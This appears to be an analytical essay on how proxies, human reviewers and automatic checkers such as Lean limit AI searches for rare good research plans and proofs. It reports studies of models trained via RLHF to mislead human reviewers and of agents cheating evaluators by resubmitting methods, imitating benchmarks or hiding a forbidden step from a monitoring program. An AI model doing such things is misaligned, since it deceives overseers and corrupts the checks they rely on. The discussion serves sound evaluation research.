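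Statistical methods can correct for a judge's known error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the true and false acceptance rates into an estimate of overall quality instead of treating every verdict as correct. This helps estimate what share of a model's outputs are good, but it doesn't show which ones. It also works poorly for very rare plans. At a rarity of 33 bits, an error of one in a billion in estimating e is larger than the share of good plans.

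### Research plans graded by a proxy

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tried something close to the optimist's proposal. They trained a language model to write research plans, which take a long time to test by experiment. Another model extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of 6,872 published machine learning papers. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan by the share of requirements it met. Unlike the model writing the plan, the grader could see the requirements, which made grading easier than planning.

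Human experts judged the plans only after training was complete. Three experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for each of 100 goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. If experts had compared four pairs of plans for every training goal, a single pass through the goals would have taken over 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

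Average scores rose moderately, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts found the trained model's plans sounder, but less feasible and less clear about how to carry them out. The grader judged cost and effort poorly, so training made the plans more complicated.

Goel and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, to check whether training was exploiting the grader. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but the stronger model's scores no longer rose with them, so the researchers used the version from step 100. The fast grader judged every plan, the stronger model checked progress during training, and people judged the final result. This saves human time only while a stronger model exists. Goel and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models would need human experts for the intermediate checks too.

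Individual verdicts were unreliable. Three frontier models voted on the same comparisons as the experts, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.297, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If both possible verdicts were equally common, the models and experts would agree on 65% of the pairs, and each vote would carry about 0.065 bits about the experts' preference. Fifteen such votes would give as much information as one reliable answer if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely when the same models vote repeatedly.

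A proxy can also reward plans for the wrong reason if the question gives away the answer. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that when the goal and the requirements come from the same part of a paper, a model can score well by paraphrasing the goal. They took goals from each paper's background and requirements from its methods and experiments. Leakage was 3.7%, compared with 12% to 34% in existing collections.

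### When the shortlist misleads the human

A proxy that imitates a person also learns that person's mistakes, so the plans it ranks highest are among those most likely to fool the human who makes the final check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. They trained models against proxies for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

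For programming, the proxy used in training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because reviewers in a pilot study mostly wrote a few easy tests. The correlation between the proxy's verdicts and a reviewer's was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two reviewers.

Training the models made reviewers approve more answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. With a proxy trained specifically on question answering, reviewers went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 65%. Even if they had accepted every correct answer, their discrimination would have fallen from 1.3 bits to 0.6. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed harder ones.

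If a shortlist had 64 bad plans for each good one, and the human making the final check accepted 65% of bad plans, over 40 bad plans would pass for each good one. The search would still fail, even though the proxy would have saved millions of years of reading.

These reviewers had only three minutes per question and ten per program. People without time limits had determined the right answers, so more careful reviewers could probably have caught many of the mistakes. Shortening each review from ten hours to ten minutes lets a person read 60 times as many plans, a gain of 5.9 bits. The shorter review is worse overall if it loses more than 5.9 bits of ability to tell good plans from bad ones on the shortlist. It is usually better to improve the proxy and keep the final review slow.

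### More reviewers and better-chosen plans

Reviewers can work in parallel, and each doubling of their number adds one bit to the rarity of the plans they can find in a given time. Within a year, 41 reviewers using a 20-bit proxy could find a plan with a rarity of 33 bits. Without a proxy, the same search would take 43 million reviewers.

More reviewers also bring more variation in standards. If each plan has one reader and one reviewer in 1,000 accepts everything, the group accepts at least one bad plan in 1,000, which limits it to 10 bits. A second reading of accepted plans solves this problem and adds little work, because reviewers reject most plans on the first reading. Organizing experts is also difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with experts on business decisions, notes that a different group of evaluators would give different scores. As the original experts become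 unavailable, adding new AI models to the comparison means repeating the whole study.

Adding reviewers can't speed up a series of questions when each depends on the answer to the one before. If a plan has 33 choices that each take ten hours to judge, 33 reviewers can settle them all in ten hours, provided the choices can be judged separately. When the searcher needs each answer to decide what to ask next, the questions take 330 hours however many reviewers are available.

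A searcher can also reduce the number of judgements by choosing which plans to have judged. Suppose a million plans can be sorted by a single quality, such as dose, and all plans above some unknown level are acceptable, although few real plans can be sorted so neatly. Asking about the middle plan and then repeatedly halving the remaining range locates the level in 20 judgements, or 200 hours. If the plans are chosen at random, the range that could contain the level shrinks only in proportion to the number of judgements, so locating it as exactly takes on the order of a million judgements.

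Christiano and colleagues used a rougher method to choose which clips people compared. They trained three reward predictors on different samples of the existing comparisons and picked the clips on which the predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random. It also can't reveal a mistake that all the predictors share.

Labelling the shortlist finds those shared mistakes, because the human sees the plans the proxy overrates. Suppose a 20-bit proxy passes 8,192 bad plans for every good one, and nine-tenths of these have the same flaw. The human will probably notice the flaw within the first few plans. If engineers can then train the proxy to reject plans with that flaw, the proxy gains 3.3 bits and the human has about 820 plans to check instead of about 8,200. The human's time is therefore worth more than the two-stage formula implies, since each rejected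 plan can also improve the proxy. But the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to notice, because the easy ones are fixed first.

### AI assistance with the evaluation

AI systems can also help the reviewer judge each plan, but the time this saves has a limited effect. If an assistant reduces a ten-hour review to one hour, the reviewer can judge ten times as many plans, which adds 3.3 bits to the search. A reviewer without a proxy would have to judge each plan in less than a thousandth of a second to find a 33-bit plan in one working year. Assistance matters more if it helps the reviewer notice errors they would have missed in a ten-hour review.

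In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith considers this problem for a field where human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI systems might soon produce far more work than people can read. He describes two ways to extend human evaluation. Decomposition splits a review into smaller tasks for people and AI systems. Distillation trains an AI system to imitate the verdicts of a labor-intensive review, then uses that system in the next review. Distillation is a version of the optimist's proposal in which the proxy can learn from a better evaluator, a person working with several assistants instead of alone.

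Decomposition can miss faults that no single part reveals. Suppose a plan has 20 parts that each take half an hour to check. Checking them separately takes ten hours. Checking all 190 pairs for conflicts, at half an hour each, takes another 95 hours, and some conflicts involve three or more parts. Carlsmith also doubts that decomposition can replace expertise. He thinks a large team of ordinary online workers would be poorly placed to evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were broken into pieces and AI systems debated the main points. However, he is discussing research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier to evaluate than research far beyond that level.

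Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. People normally do both. For example, researchers trust a colleague's result partly because they know the colleague is trying to do good research. Similar evidence about an AI system is harder to get, so a reviewer may need to examine its work more closely than a colleague's.

Evaluating the process could still save a great deal of human time, because people would do it once for each generator instead of once for each plan. They could test the generator on problems with checkable answers and study its internal workings, then rely on it to some extent on other problems. This depends on the generator behaving the same way when nobody can check its answers, which a system that deliberately misleads its evaluators might not do.

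Human review need not hold up the work either. Carlsmith suggests that automated research could continue while people evaluate the results and step in only if they find a problem. This suits research that people can discard later, but it is much less suitable for plans with irreversible effects. If an AI system takes one action a minute and reviewers need ten hours to find a fault in the first, the system will have taken 600 more by then.

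Training a proxy for conceptual work is also difficult because experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. More labels would reduce random mistakes but not this disagreement, so developers would have to decide whose judgement the proxy should imitate.

### Outcomes that take years to observe

Even ten hours of careful thought may be a poor way to judge whether a plan will work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out one research idea each. Of these ideas, 24 came from an AI system and 19 from human experts. The work took an average of 103 hours per idea. Expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones experts had given the ideas beforehand.

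| Overall score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human experts' ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The scores of the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. Their final score was lower, which could be due to chance because there were only 43 projects, but their early advantage had gone. For most measures, the scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated. The experts' scores from reading the ideas were therefore a proxy for the actual results, and they favoured the AI system. Anyone who used these scores to choose which ideas to pursue would have picked too many of the AI system's ideas.

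Carrying out the ideas on a shortlist takes a lot of work but is possible. At 103 hours each, testing 65 ideas would take one researcher about 6,700 hours, or a little over three working years, and a team could do it in months. But extra people can't shorten the wait for an outcome. If a medical treatment takes five years to show its effect, researchers can test many treatments at once but complete only four rounds in 20 years. A search in which each of 33 comparisons depends on the previous result would take 165 years.

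Carlsmith makes the same point about training AI systems on long-term results, such as whether a business strategy made money. These results are few and arrive slowly. They also come from plans the generator produced years earlier, so a proxy trained on them may fail on current plans, as the Pong predictor did when all its comparisons came from the start of training.

Researchers rely on early signs, such as whether a tumour has shrunk after a few months. These can shorten each round from years to months, but someone has to check that they predict the final outcome. To show with 95% confidence that an early sign wrongly approves fewer than 1% of ineffective treatments, researchers would need to test it on about 300 ineffective treatments and find that it rejected all of them. They would also have to follow patients on those treatments long enough to confirm that the treatments didn't work.

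## What searches with automatic checks and with human review have found

A computer can check a formal proof or run a program without waiting years to see whether a plan works. With such a check, a search can go through a great many candidates without anyone reading the failures. But building the check can take experts months.

### Programs scored by other programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs that solve a problem. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and an evaluator that scores every candidate. The generator, a group of language models, modifies the better programs found so far. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles each new program, scores it and keeps only correct programs that rank highly. It also tries to keep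 the programs varied, so the search doesn't spend all its effort on versions of one idea.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). AlphaEvolve had earlier improved a bound on how many equal balls can touch one ball of the same size. It suits such problems because a good arrangement of balls is hard to find, but a program can check it by measuring distances. The rediscoveries show that the search can reach good solutions, although some of those solutions may have been in the language models' training data.

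*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the evaluator's constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only when they saw early results.

Benchmarks of unsolved mathematical problems have also had faulty checkers, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. One benchmark, HorizonMath, asks for an exact formula and accepts any that matches a known numerical value to high precision. A model could pass by copying the digits, so HorizonMath needs a language model to reject such shortcuts. The research organization Epoch AI removed two problems from another benchmark in July 2026 because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution on that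 benchmark counts towards the headline result only if the program accepts it and a mathematician then confirms it.

### Formal proofs on a fixed budget

Most open problems in mathematics call for a proof, not an object that a program can measure. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tested whether AI systems could prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 problems still open in August 2026.

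The checking program, Comparator, is designed to guard against cheating by the model. It accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly the statement given, uses only Lean's standard axioms and passes a fresh check by Lean's core program. A model therefore can't succeed by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Bugs in Lean or Comparator could still let a bad proof through, and so could a formal statement that doesn't express the intended problem. AI software wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom reviewed them. He had to review each statement only once, however many proofs the models submitted.

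Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The software had calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, so its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out a third solution, which had cost $405. They estimate that at $300 per attempt, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts.

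Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000. Together, the attempts solved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
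| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra's average success rate over these 192 attempts was 7%, but hardly any of the problems had a rate near that. Astra solved two every time and failed on 56 every time. Epoch tried each of those 56 only two to five times, so the evidence about any one of them is weak. Three failures, for example, show with 95% confidence only that the success rate on that problem is below 63%. Each attempt also involves far more than sampling a single answer, because the model can run Lean as it works and repair the steps that fail.

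Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, but writing a correct proof in Lean can be very hard. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof cited a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model may therefore find a correct argument, but the money for the search may run out before the model can formalize it.

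Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release by OpenAI. The problems were the same as in August, but the generators and budgets had changed. Solutions that were very rare for the models Epoch tested were evidently less rare for OpenAI's newer model.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It grouped 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, into 372 families of related results. The model had received roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service.

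If each family solved one of the problems, and all the solutions were correct, the model succeeded about 9% of the time, a rarity of 3.4 bits. This estimate is rough because a family may cover more than one problem, and because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

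About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Checking the others depends on people reading the argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised 14 more because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

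Together these make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors could be much higher, depending on how many manuscripts experts have read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean versions.

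Poor writing slows the reading. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. He said that as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Reviewers who discard papers like these will reject some correct proofs.

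A Lean proof doesn't show that the paper published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. It said the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and check it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked only the Lean proof, and mathematicians still have to check the written one.

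The further results OpenAI announced on 26 October include a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that finding values that make a logical formula true takes exponentially long in the worst case. If the disproof holds, the worst-case search takes less time than most experts believed, but it may still take far too long in practice, and P versus NP remains open. OpenAI published a Lean proof, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are among those examining the result.

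OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of modern physics, is consistent enough to exist as a precise mathematical object. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists study it, so other experts can't yet look for errors. The day before the announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who sees a result first. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the panel objected partly because choosing early readers can bias the selection of reviewers.

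### Work that experts have to judge

The First Proof project gives some idea of the work needed to check written proofs by hand. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, and four AI systems tried them. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 proofs submitted, with two or three referees per proof. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. According to Scientific American, the referees met for two days to speed up a process that normally takes half a year or more. If 58% of OpenAI's 372 families have no Lean proof of their main result, assigning two or three referees to each of those results would require about 430 to 650 reviews.

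Whole research projects are harder to judge than proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

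The agents completed all the engineering, from literature reviews to hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In one project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both projects ended with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

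The agents also had a fast evaluator, a second AI that reviewed their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that AI systems may judge research better than they produce it, in which case training against such reviews could bring quick progress. But they can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

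The study is small, with two main runs, two pilots and one repeat using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because ordinary conference reviews are unreliable. In two experiments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, separate committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

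These figures imply that the second committee accepts half of the papers that the first accepted and one in six of those it rejected, so one committee's acceptance provides only about 1.6 bits of evidence about whether another would agree. If every paper had a one in six chance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 84% chance of at least one acceptance, and could announce it without mentioning the rejections.

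Software reviewers often respond to a growing supply of AI-written code by checking it less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company over time, is named for the gap between writing and reviewing speeds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and found that most of those people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core developers did.

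When people do review AI-written code, it takes them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. Slow human review doesn't necessarily limit how many plans people adopt, because they can approve changes they haven't read, but then their approval provides no evidence that the code is good.

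### Alignment methods scored by benchmarks

The same model did much better on research that could be scored automatically. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes of computing on it, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

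For each failure, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five public benchmarks. The score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57%, but a geometric mean of 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, its total score is zero. The evaluator also disqualified a method if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

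The agents improved their scores on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. In separate simulated conversations, the chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case, and their gains carried over to larger models. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Using varied tests seems to have made it harder to score well without fixing the behaviour.

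Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed ideas. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by noise in their scores, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

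Fast scoring made so many attempts possible. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, not counting the computing used for training. A person who needed ten hours to judge each of the 150 methods would have taken nine working months.

Automatic monitoring caught agents trying to cheat the evaluator in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method in case random variation gave it a higher score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that the monitors missed.

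Much alignment research has no comparable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks where good work is hard to recognize, AI agents could make systematic errors that both they and human reviewers overlook. Developers might then be confident that a system is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, so their success is weak evidence about tasks where work is hard to judge.

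### How far the searches can be compared

| Search | What accepts a result | Reported success | What is known about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | a scoring program written for each problem | most best-known constructions matched, several improved | results for the set of 67, but not for earlier uses |
| Epoch AI's fixed-budget run | Lean | 2 of 68 | every attempt reported |
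| OpenAI's manuscripts | Lean for about 42% of main results, readers for the others | 372 families from about 4,000 problems | a rough total, but not the failed problems |
| Chen and colleagues | benchmark scores | improvement on 10 of 10 failures | scores for every valid method |
| Kirgis and colleagues | the original authors | 0 of 2 | every run described |

The searches with automatic checks found more, but the table can't show that the checks were the reason. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one study at reducing a small model's known fault below its starting level, and failed in another to write a paper fit for a leading conference. The first goal is much easier, so good plans were probably more common in that task regardless of how they were evaluated. A reliable and fast check isn't enough either, since four of the five models in Epoch's run had one and found nothing.

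People also tend to build automatic checks for problems they already understand well. Those problems may be easier for an AI system because they are well understood, regardless of how fast the evaluator is.

Unreported failures make success look more common than it is. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that AI successes in mathematics "are announced and failures are not". Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem are still out of reach. Several mathematicians also suspect, because some of the published problems are so specific, that the model posed them itself. A model that can choose its own questions may choose ones it can answer, so its success rate might not apply to questions people bring to it.

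Several of the figures come from organizations with an interest in the outcome. OpenAI reported the number of problems and the computing time, chose the manuscripts, and has not released the prompts. In the study on alignment failures, Anthropic's model did the research and two of the three authors were at Anthropic, although they published their code and benchmarks. Epoch's figures are easier to check, because anyone can run its software on the same 68 statements.

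To separate the evaluator's effect from the rarity of good plans, researchers would have to test one generator on the same problems with two different evaluators. For example, a model could work on a set of conjectures with Lean available throughout, and again with only a referee's verdict on each finished proof. Lean could then check the final proofs from both runs, so that the referee's mistakes wouldn't affect the count of correct proofs.
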